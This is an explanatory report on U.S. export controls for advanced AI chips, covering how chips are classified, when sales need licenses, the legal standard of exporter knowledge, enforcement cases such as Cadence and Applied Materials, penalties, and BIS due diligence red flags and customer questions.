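# Due diligence in U.S. exports of advanced chips, and its reliance on public information and market data

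## Which chips are controlled, and how do they reach buyers who may not have them?

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful computer chips, which companies use to train and run artificial intelligence, mainly to keep them from China's armed forces and weapons programs. Much of the work falls on sellers, who must find out who will use a chip, where and for what before they ship it or a server that contains it. In these inquiries, known as due diligence, the U.S. government expects sellers to consider public information, commercial market data and whether the order makes sense for that buyer, as well as what the customer tells them.

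The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR apply to "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military applications, and to purely commercial ones, according to the export glossary of the University of Arkansas at Little Rock (UALR). BIS singled out chips because, according to its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), China uses them to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous military systems, and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

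### What counts as an advanced chip

The EAR's control list gives each kind of item an entry number. Advanced chips fall under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. A server may also fall under the list's entries for encryption equipment, where the suffix ".z" marks one that contains a controlled chip, as in 5A992.z.

The test for a chip is arithmetical. BIS printed the full text of 3A090 in a February 2025 correction to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and it rests on a quantity called total processing performance (TPP):

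TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If the chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Datasheets usually count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the advertised figure already includes the factor of 2 and a reader can multiply it by the bit length to get the TPP. In BIS's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits give a TPP of 4,800.

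The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. A chip at or above it falls under 3A090.a, as does a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers, such as one with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 270 square millimeters or less. Entry 3A090.b covers a range of weaker chips below those limits. A chip neither designed nor marketed for data centers is exempt from both entries unless its TPP is at least 4,800.

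For example, Nvidia lists its H100, a widely used data center chip, at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, with an asterisk meaning "with sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data, and the rate without it is half, as *H100*, a page by the German university computing service Tübingen ML Cloud, explains. The EAR use the rate without sparsity, which gives about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the result is the same. Using the listed figure by mistake would give about 31,700.

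### When a sale needs a license

Anyone with a chip's datasheet can classify it. Determining whether a particular sale needs a license is harder, because that also depends on where the chip is going, who will use it, for what, and who owns the buyer.

The EAR sort countries into groups, and a seller needs a license to ship the strongest chips, or servers that contain them, to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for some countries that also belong to groups of closer partners. Group D:5 holds the countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China. Hong Kong counts as China, and BIS treats Macau the same way. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement has also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil since November 19, 2026, except when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered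 in the United States.

An export to an acceptable country may still need a license. The buyer may be on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties to which exports need a license that it often refuses. The use may be forbidden, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence, and then a license can be necessary for any destination if the seller has "knowledge" of it, a legal term that covers more than certainty. The seller also needs a license if the customer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the customer operates.

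Suppose two companies in the same Malaysian business park had ordered identical H100 servers in the summer of 2026, before Malaysia joined the list of destinations. The Malaysian-owned company could have received its server without a license, provided no other restriction applied, but the company whose ultimate parent was in Beijing would have needed a license. The seller could not have told the two buyers apart by the goods they ordered or their address.

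### The controls since 2022

BIS built these rules up in stages and withdrew some of them along the way.

- October 2022: with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS introduces the first controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and on items bound for supercomputers in China.
- January 2023: BIS adds Macau, to prevent diversion to China, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items Expanded* records.
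- October 2023: a further rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), splits entry 3A090 into ".a" and ".b", creates the ".z" entries and brings in the ultimate-parent test from November 17.
- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, formally *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), with a license requirement for the whole world. A day later it publishes due diligence rules for chip factories and packagers.
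- May 2025: the Trump administration's BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and publishes guidance on diversion.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) starts to judge applications to sell chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case. One condition in the Federal Register text caps those shipments at half the volume of the product that goes to customers for use in the United States.
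- May 2026: BIS states that sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need a license.
- November 2026: with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS extends the controls to large-scale rental of computing power, adds the five countries named above and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The dispute over foreign subsidiaries

The May 2026 statement was necessary because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had moved the ultimate-parent test from one part of the EAR to another. The test began in § 744.23(a)(3), where BIS gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China with a location elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for ".a" chips to § 742.6, as part of the new worldwide license. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and companies began to ask whether the ultimate-parent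 test still applied.

BIS answered on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said that the test was still in force because the test predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the policy of non-enforcement applied only to buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. On June 17, BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that servers containing ".a" chips also count.

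Officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which retells Bloomberg's reporting, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" was circulating in Washington two days before the statement. Officials then spent the week arguing over whether their policy had let Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100, without licenses. The article puts the gap at nearly 18 months, though only about 12 months passed between the non-enforcement announcement and the statement.

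BIS probably has the stronger legal argument. It says it suspended the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and the parent test was not new. Its May 2025 guidance also advised sellers to find out where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. But that guidance covered licenses for particular destinations and dangerous end uses, and did not mention a license requirement based on the parent's headquarters, so an exporter who read it quickly could have misunderstood the rule. The 2026 statement also let bona fide data centers keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". The law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* interprets this as covering chips that may have arrived without a valid license. BIS would hardly have needed this provision if it believed that every seller had understood the rule. The November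 2026 rule restates the test, so the question remains open only for sales in the months between.

### Following one server

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a server with eight H100s is assembled in California with chips from Taiwan, then goes through a distributor in Singapore to a data center in Malaysia.

Nvidia designs the chip and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates it. Even if a chip from Taiwan never enters the United States, it can fall under the EAR through the "foreign direct product" rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with U.S. technology. On this route, the chips do enter the United States, where a partner firm builds them into a server. Nvidia knows that firm through contracts and regular orders. Nvidia knows about the server's eventual owner only what the firm chooses to pass on and what Nvidia finds out for itself.

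The server maker becomes the exporter when it sends the finished machine to Singapore. It has a purchase order, a delivery address and the distributor's payment record, but none of these shows where the machine will run. BIS therefore suggests asking each customer whether it is the purchaser, a consignee (a party that takes delivery) or the end user, and whether it plans to use the goods, hold them in stock, resell them or rent out computing power. A distributor that buys for stock may not have a customer yet, in which case the server maker cannot learn the end user's name before shipment.

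When the distributor sells the server to Malaysia, it becomes a reexporter. BIS defines a reexport in *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2024) as a shipment from one foreign country to another. Goods in transit count as going to their final destination, so a server sent to China through Singapore counts as going to China. Because the distributor deals with the buyer directly and could visit the building, it is better placed than anyone further up the chain to notice that a supposed data center has almost no power supply.

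The company that runs the data center is often not the one that owns the server. BIS advises sellers to get written confirmation from the data center that the end user is allowed to operate there. If the owner later hands the server to another company in Malaysia, the server crosses no border, so customs will have no record of the change. Under the EAR this is an "in-country transfer", a change of end user or end use within one country, and the owner has to work out whether it needs a license. Nvidia, the server maker and the distributor may never hear of it.

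The renter comes last, and can log in from anywhere and pay by the hour or by the year. The cloud provider, which rents out the computing power, can see the renter's account name, payment and network connection, but may not see who the renter's customers or owners are. The companies that supplied the server usually have no information about the renter.

### Smuggled hardware and rented access

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorized user, use or place. A server may leave its Malaysian data center for China, or never reach Malaysia at all. It may also stay in Malaysia but pass to a company not named in the paperwork. In each case the server is moved or changes hands, and a timely check can find a shipping record or an empty rack.

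With rented access, the machine stays where it is and the customer uses it remotely. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent an H100 server from a Malaysian-owned provider, even though its own Malaysian subsidiary could not buy the same server unless the seller had a license. The main exception concerned weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a cloud provider could need a license if the supplier had knowledge that the provider would train AI models for such purposes on behalf of Chinese companies.

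In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said its November 2026 rule was meant to align the treatment of remote access with the existing controls on physical shipment. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deals with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". In early 2026, a Malaysian data center full of Nvidia servers, with a Chinese company as its main customer, would have looked much the same from the outside whether it was a lawful rental business, the site of an unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary, or a stop for servers on their way to China.

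## When does the law treat an exporter as knowing about diversion?

If servers sold to that Malaysian data center later turned up in China, the seller's legal position would depend largely on what it knew when it shipped them. Under the EAR, a seller "knows" about diversion if it is aware that diversion is highly probable, even if it has no proof and no one has told it. BIS can infer that awareness from how the seller handled the evidence it had. Other violations require no knowledge, so a company can commit them while believing it is following the rules.

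### What counts as knowledge

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines "knowledge". BIS quoted most of the definition in its July 2025 *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, a settlement with a maker of chip-design tools. The definition begins with "positive knowledge" that a circumstance exists or is "substantially certain to occur". A seller has positive knowledge if its customer has written that the servers will go to Shenzhen.

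The definition also includes "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur, but does not give a percentage. Suppose a new customer has no data center, cannot explain what the servers are for and wants them delivered to a freight forwarder in Hong Kong. Even if nobody has told the seller that the servers are going to China, the seller would struggle to deny that it was likely.

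The rest of the definition concerns proof, because sellers rarely record that they think a shipment is probably illegal. BIS may infer awareness from "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" or from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". A sales manager who reads a credit report showing that the customer has no business, and files it without telling anyone, is disregarding a known fact. Willful avoidance would include no longer ordering credit reports because the last few revealed problems.

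"Know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" are variants of the defined term "knowledge". All of them require the seller to have been aware of at least a high probability of diversion, although in ordinary speech people can have reason to know something they never noticed.

The high-probability standard has been in the EAR since 1996, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog. It has been in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the U.S. law against bribing foreign officials, since 1988, where it mostly concerns companies whose agents pay the bribes. An exporter that sells through distributors is in a similar position, because it may profit from not asking what the distributors do next.

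In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of "knowledge" and replacing the words "high probability". The change would have made it easier to hold a seller liable for missing what a sensible exporter would have noticed. The definition BIS quoted in 2025 still has the older wording, so in principle a seller that was merely careless has a defense against a charge of acting with knowledge.

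### Going ahead despite a violation

Knowledge creates some license requirements, and it also triggers a much wider ban called General Prohibition Ten. Nobody may go ahead with a transaction in an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with that item. The ban covers selling, shipping, financing, buying, storing, using, lending and servicing. Acting with such knowledge is itself a violation under § 764.2(e).

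The ban therefore still applies to a server after its first sale. If the server reached China without the required license, a technician who knows this may not repair it, and a lender who knows this may not finance its resale. A seller that learns of the diversion only after delivery could break the rule by then sending spare parts, though learning of the diversion is not itself a violation.

In the earlier example, a server goes from California to Malaysia through a distributor in Singapore. If the distributor secretly sends it to China instead, the distributor has made an unlicensed reexport. BIS could in theory also accuse the server maker of an unlicensed export under the rule on goods in transit. But to charge the server maker with acting with knowledge, BIS would need evidence that the maker's staff were aware of a high probability that the server was bound for China.

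### When a seller may take the customer's word

BIS explains how companies should act under this standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, Supplement No. 3 to part 732 of the EAR, which dates from 1996. If the information that reaches a company contains no red flags, the company has "no affirmative duty" to "inquire, verify, or otherwise 'go behind'" what the customer has told it, unless there is "an express requirement in the EAR".

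A red flag ends that protection. The company then has a duty to look into the suspicious circumstances and ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. BIS's non-exhaustive list of red flags includes a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who offers cash for an expensive item that companies normally finance, and a customer who declines routine installation.

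After asking about a red flag, the company has to review all its information again. It may ship if it can explain the red flag. Otherwise, BIS advises it to drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a license application. A company that ships anyway runs "the risk of having had 'knowledge'". BIS may thus treat an unresolved red flag as evidence of knowledge, but the inference is not automatic.

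The guidance refers repeatedly to information "that comes to your firm". A company does not have to look for red flags, but it may not block such information from reaching it, a practice BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a company that instructs its sales force to tell customers not to discuss the real end use. Such a policy would not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, and BIS warns that a company with no procedure for getting such information to responsible senior officials could be blinding itself.

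This does not cover a seller that never searches for a customer's name online. Such a seller has not blocked any incoming information, so it has probably done nothing wrong under the older parts of the guidance.

### Later advice and its legal force

BIS has since asked exporters to do more. In October 2022, in response to an exporter's question, it listed public information and proprietary market data as part of appropriate due diligence. In its May 2025 guidance on diversion, it advised sellers to look into end users and ultimate parent companies. A company that follows this advice routinely checks its customers' statements against other sources, even when it has seen no red flag.

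BIS has also added red flags to the supplement itself. One later addition applies whenever the ultimate owner or user of an item is uncertain, particularly for goods whose sellers would typically know this. BIS gives advanced computing items as an example. A chip seller that does not know its end user therefore has a red flag and cannot simply rely on what the customer says. For chips, this addition probably matters more than the general advice, because it makes missing information a reason to inquire.

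These documents differ in legal force.

| Text | Does it bind exporters? | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Yes, as an act of Congress | BIS's powers and the basis for penalties |
| Numbered sections of the EAR | Yes | License requirements, the definition of knowledge, General Prohibition Ten |
| Supplement No. 3 to part 732 | Part of the EAR, but BIS writes that its guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR" | The steps for handling red flags, and the list of them |
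| BIS's explanation published with a new rule | Not by itself, though it shows how BIS understands the rule | For example, BIS's account of a duty to determine ownership |
| Answers to exporters' questions and the May 2025 guidance | No | Advice on public information, market data and questions for customers |

A company that skips a recommended check and sells to an honest customer has not broken the law. If the customer turns out to be a smuggler, BIS must still show that the company was aware of a high probability of diversion before charging the company with acting with knowledge. But BIS's published guidance can help it show this. Once BIS has publicly described a fact as suspicious, a seller that had that information will find it hard to argue that it meant nothing. BIS could also present a decision to skip a standard check as willful avoidance, although the seller could answer that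 BIS had only recommended the check.

### What BIS treated as knowledge at Cadence

Cadence Design Systems, based in San Jose, California, makes software and hardware for designing chips. From 2002, its Chinese subsidiary sold to Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. In February 2015, BIS put the university on the Entity List for using U.S. components in the TianHe supercomputers, which BIS linked to nuclear weapons work. Over the next five years, the subsidiary made 56 unlicensed sales and loans to CSCC, worth a total of $45.3 million.

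BIS drew much of its evidence from ordinary business records. In May 2015, an employee in China warned colleagues by email to be careful which name they used for the customer, and called the subject "too sensitive". Sales staff addressed training course invitations for people from CSCC to the university's School of Computer and stated that the university would pay the costs. One salesperson's expense report named the university twice. Cadence's engineers serviced machines on the university's grounds. One technician described the site as a "military based campus", and another said it had no internet access because of its strict military rules.

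A check of public information could have produced some of the evidence. The customer database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. No such address exists, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. In August 2016, a regional vice president told a colleague that CSCC was a chip designer for the TianHe supercomputer, which was the reason the university was on the Entity List. Anyone who compared that email with the reason for the listing would have seen the problem. Cadence went on to sell CSCC more than $43 million worth of goods.

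Cadence's credit checks on CSCC also failed. In April 2020, a credit manager reported that "there is literally nothing about them in English", that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese, and that two commercial credit databases had no entry for CSCC. Cadence had been reviewing CSCC's credit since 2011 without ever seeing its accounts. A finance executive suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, and $15.6 million of exports followed. A seller has to deal with a search that finds nothing, because that result is also information about the customer.

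In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter assuring it that no forbidden user or use was involved. A customer hiding its identity has little reason to refuse such a letter, and Cadence's engineers already knew where they had installed the equipment.

Cadence's U.S. lawyers found the connection only in September 2020, when they stepped up their checks after the rules on military users changed. They then stopped sales to CSCC. Sales staff, engineers and finance managers had already each held part of the evidence for years. BIS counted what the staff knew as the company's knowledge, in line with the warning in its guidance.

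In the order, BIS alleged that the sales and technical staff "had reason to know" that CSCC was an alias, but it alleged only that the finance staff and senior managers had information that "should have prompted further due diligence". The second phrase does not appear in the definition of knowledge, and it comes close to the reasonable-person test that BIS had proposed in 2004. BIS used a similar phrase in its summary of the case, as an alternative to "reason to know".

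The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* presents the case as BIS's answer to members of Congress who had complained in late 2024 that the agency was not using the full definition of knowledge. But Cadence also pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy, and according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million*, the exports took place "despite having knowledge that CSCC was an alias". With that evidence, BIS hardly needed the broadest part of the definition, so the case does not settle whether an empty credit file and a false address would have been enough on their own.

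After Cadence stopped the sales, it agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that was not yet on the Entity List. Some employees thought of CSCC and Phytium as "the same customer". The earlier exports of the software and designs had been illegal, and Cadence had reason to know it, so transferring them to Phytium was a further violation under General Prohibition Ten. A chip seller that discovers a diversion could make the same mistake by letting an associated company take over the servers.

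### Violations without knowledge

BIS did not allege knowledge in three of its 61 charges against Cadence. The company had procedures for cutting off customers that BIS added to the Entity List, but gaps in its systems still let Mikron and the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC download software. Most of the downloads were useless without license keys, which Cadence did not send. BIS charged the company anyway under § 764.2(a), the general ban on prohibited conduct.

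Exporting without a required license is enough for a civil violation of this kind. *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, points out that the Entity List requirements do not depend on the exporter's knowledge, unlike other end-use and end-user rules in the same part of the EAR.

The largest recent example is BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, from February 2026. Applied Materials makes chipmaking machines called ion implanters. It had been sending equipment for them from Massachusetts directly to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. In September 2020 it began building the equipment partly in Massachusetts, then finishing it in South Korea and shipping it from there. BIS counted 54 illegal shipments and two attempts. Its charges, under § 764.2(a) and (c), did not allege knowledge.

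Yet the order contains facts that suggest Applied Materials acted with knowledge. On September 25, 2020, BIS told the company in writing that certain shipments to SMIC needed a license. The next day, a managing director told staff that they needed to go "into hyper drive" on South Korea. The company also had experience with the rules, since it had a compliance program and had applied for more than 1,100 licenses. BIS may have had enough evidence to charge the company with acting with knowledge, but it did not need that charge to impose a penalty of $252 million, which BIS (2026) described as the maximum allowed by statute.

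Smaller companies have also paid penalties. The German company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million after distributors for one of its Chinese subsidiaries transferred about $2.8 million of goods to an SMIC company within China. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that Exyte had disclosed the transfers voluntarily, that the distributors were remote from it, and that the goods were "EAR99" items, which are subject to the EAR but not on the control list. *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a $1.7 million penalty against a company called Coastal for sales to SMIC companies. BIS alleged that Coastal had no formal export compliance policies or was not aware that it needed licenses, and neither was a defense.

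### The Affiliates Rule

A company on the Entity List can set up a new company under another name. Until September 29, 2025, the list's restrictions did not apply to a legally distinct foreign subsidiary of a listed company unless BIS listed the subsidiary separately. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, then extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed parties. BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury Department's sanctions and also applied it to its list of military end users and to certain sanctioned parties.

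The rule applies its 50 percent test separately at each level of ownership. In an example from Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ*, one listed company owns 35 percent of company C and another owns 15 percent, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of company D, the rule also covers D, even though multiplying the shares would give the listed companies only a quarter of D. The rule does not cover a company that a listed party controls without owning half of it, or the unlisted parent of a listed company.

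BIS wrote that exporters are strictly liable, meaning liable without knowledge or fault, and that the rule "creates an affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties to a transaction. The older guidance is much less strict, letting a seller rely on the customer's word unless it sees a red flag.

The red flag that BIS added to Supplement No. 3 is narrower and applies once the exporter has knowledge that a party has a listed owner. The exporter must then determine the percentage that owner holds or, if it cannot, obtain a license where the owner would need one, unless an exception applies. A seller that never looked at its customer's ownership might avoid that duty, but it would still be liable if the customer turned out to be half-owned by a listed company. BIS also told exporters to treat a significant minority stake or overlapping board members as a red flag.

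BIS conceded that tracing ownership would be harder than checking names against a list, especially when a listed company is privately held and little about its ownership is public. The government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of restricted parties, would no longer name every company covered by the Entity List restrictions. BIS pointed exporters to private vendors that analyze ownership, so in practice some exporters would have had to buy commercial data to meet a legal obligation.

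The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025. Kharon attributes the suspension to trade talks with China. It was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027. As of early December 2026, neither the rule nor the red flag that came with it is in effect.

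Selling to affiliates of listed companies is still risky during the suspension. Kharon quotes BIS's position that exporters would probably break the rules by dealing with an affiliate that acts as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed one. BIS also encourages extra checks when an exporter has knowledge that goods are going to an affiliate of a listed company. The suspension leaves a smaller gap for advanced chips than for most goods, because the ultimate-parent test still covers Chinese-owned companies, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List.

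### Penalties

According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount normally rises with inflation each year, but the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that a government shutdown left a gap in the price data, so the 2025 figure still applies. A violation involving a $100,000 shipment could cost the seller up to $374,474, and one involving a $1 million shipment could cost up to $2 million.

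Criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. The Export Control Reform Act reserves them for willful violations, which broadly means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. This is harder to prove than awareness of a high probability that a shipment would be diverted. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which could be worse than a fine for a business that depends on foreign sales.

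According to BIS, Cadence paid it $95 million, slightly more than twice the value of its sales and loans to CSCC. Applied Materials paid exactly twice the value of its shipments, although BIS had not charged it with knowledge. Judging by these two cases, a company cannot count on a much lower civil penalty just because BIS did not accuse it of knowing. The clearer difference is that Cadence also pleaded guilty to a crime, which brought its total payments to more than $140 million.

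Civil and criminal penalties for export control violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to BIS's annual report. A few large cases can greatly change these totals, and the civil penalty for Cadence alone was almost six times the 2024 total. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that government training and outreach for exporters has slowed at the same time, so companies have less help following the rules as penalties rise.

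The government still considers the maximum penalty too low. In February 2026 testimony, the Commerce Department (2026) compared it with the maximum for violating arms export rules, about $1.2 million per transaction. The U.S. Senate bill *ECRA Penalty Increase Act* would raise the fixed amount in the Export Control Reform Act from $300,000, the figure before inflation adjustments, to $1.2 million, and the alternative from twice to four times the value of the transaction. Under those limits, Applied Materials could have faced a penalty of about $505 million. Higher limits would make less difference to sellers with little money. BIS suspended Coastal's $1.7 million penalty for a year because, as Arnold & Porter report, the company had shown it had limited ability to pay.

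## What should an exporter ask before shipping advanced chips?

On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published five pages of guidance on diversion for companies that sell advanced chips and servers. It contains eleven red flags, seven due diligence actions and a list of information to collect from customers. The guidance is not binding, but it shows what BIS thinks a chip seller should ask.

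BIS recommends the seven actions for new customers and for cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1. Most countries in that group belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, and the group does not include Malaysia or Singapore. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), BIS expects sellers to take these actions even when they see no red flag, and could treat a failure to update internal policies as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. The guidance supports the first claim, since it does not make the actions depend on a red flag. The warning about penalties is a prediction, though BIS did hold ignored warning signs against Cadence.

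How reliable an answer is depends on where the seller gets it. A dishonest buyer can write whatever it likes in a signed statement. Public records are harder to manipulate, and the buyer cannot edit the seller's own sales records. To pass a site visit, the buyer needs access to a real building with enough electricity to run the chips.

### The seller's own sales records

Two of the red flags compare the customer's purchases before and after October 2022, when the first controls on advanced chips began. One applies if the customer had never received such chips before then, and the other if it had but its purchases have risen significantly since. Before the controls, a Chinese company could buy the chips directly and had little reason to use an intermediary, so a customer that started buying them or bought more afterwards might be acting as one.

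A seller's records cover only its own sales, so they don't show whether a new customer has been buying from a competitor for years. To find out, the seller would have to ask the customer or look for outside evidence. The two red flags also apply to every customer except those whose purchases stayed roughly level or fell, so they catch many honest companies that joined the AI boom. A match is a reason to ask more questions, but by itself it is weak evidence about the customer.

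### Public records and searches

A seller can check six more red flags with a company registry, a map, a search engine and the government's lists of restricted parties:

- The customer gives a home address and no other place where it will use the chips, and it is ordering too many for personal use.
- The customer, or the company receiving the goods, has little or no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
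- The consignee is a business that would not normally need many advanced chips, such as a bank, a mail center, a freight forwarder or a retailer outside electronics.
- The customer has the same address as a party on the Consolidated Screening List, or a similar one.
- The end user's address belongs to something like a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- The purchaser's address is in one of the country groups to which advanced chips need a license.

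The last of these is mainly a reminder to check whether the sale needs a license. It is most useful when the goods are being shipped somewhere other than the buyer's location, for example when a company in Shenzhen orders servers for delivery to Malaysia.

Three of the seven actions use the same kinds of sources. BIS advises sellers to check when the customer was incorporated, for example, whether it was after October 2022. It also advises them to trace the customer's ownership for any parent headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and to consider whether the customer's line of business fits the order.

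Some of these checks are easy to defeat. Smugglers can put up a convincing website in a day and replace a virtual office with a rented room. They cannot backdate a company's registration, but they can buy an old, dormant company. It is harder for the seller to establish who owns the buyer, because a registry may show only the direct shareholder, which may itself be a company in another country.

### The customer's word

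The seller has to ask the customer for everything else. One red flag applies when the seller does not know where the chips will finally be installed, cannot determine whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or gets a refusal or an incomplete answer. Missing information is itself the warning sign, as it is under the older red flag for uncertain owners and users.

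Before doing business with any customer, foreign or domestic, the seller should tell it that the chips are subject to the EAR and that sending them on to certain countries requires a license. The customer will then find it hard to claim later that it did not know. BIS also warned that it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for training AI models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of Chinese companies, even if they have broken no rule. This gives honest cloud providers their own reason to be careful about their customers.

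The seller should then ask for an end-user certification that names all the parties, the end user and the intended use. The customer should also promise not to pass the chips on for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS suggests collecting the following details, and asks new customers for a copy of their business license as well:

- the customer's name, address, contact details, website, line of business and role in the sale
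- what it will do with the chips: use them, hold them in stock, resell them or rent out computing power
- the name and address of the next buyer, if it will resell them, and of the end user, if it knows who that is
- the addresses for delivery and installation
- the headquarters of the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents
- the items in the order and their control list entries
- a commitment to follow the EAR and to pass the same requirements on to its own customers
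- the signature, title, phone number and email address of the person certifying all this, with the date

Sellers that already use their own end-use statements can keep them and add whatever seems useful. BIS tells sellers to check the answers for mistakes and inconsistencies, such as a phone number from a different country than the customer's. A customer's refusal to sign may also be a red flag.

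Cloud providers get an extra question, which BIS words in two ways. The red flag applies if a provider cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. The suggested attestation is narrower in one respect, because it only requires the provider to declare that it is not giving anyone access to train AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. A provider that rents chips to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations could truthfully sign the attestation and still raise the red flag. At the time, a provider could have such customers without breaking any rule.

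A dishonest customer can sign any of these documents, but a detailed statement gives the seller facts to check independently, such as an installation address to visit or a parent company to look up. It also creates evidence against the customer if the answers are false.

### When the EAR require a signed statement

The EAR's rules on end-use statements are in BIS's *Part 748*, which covers license applications. As of May 2026, only some applications need such a statement. For advanced chips, the main case is China. With some exceptions, an exporter applying to send computers to mainland China must get an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, whatever the computers are worth. For most other controlled goods that need a license, including chips, the requirement starts above $50,000. The ministry signs and seals the statement, which names the end user and the end use.

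For other countries, the usual document is a "Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser", written on the customer's letterhead or on a BIS form. It is mandatory only for certain major defense equipment, although BIS may demand one for any license application. A server maker selling to a Malaysian-owned company in the summer of 2026 did not need a license, so Part 748 did not require it to get any statement.

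A seller writing its own form could still borrow the signing rules in Part 748. The signer must have personal knowledge of the facts, authority to bind the customer, and the power to control what happens to the goods. The customer may not delegate signing to someone whose position lacks that authority, so an outside sales agent could not sign. Nobody may alter the statement after it is signed. If the customer's plans change, it must promptly send a new statement.

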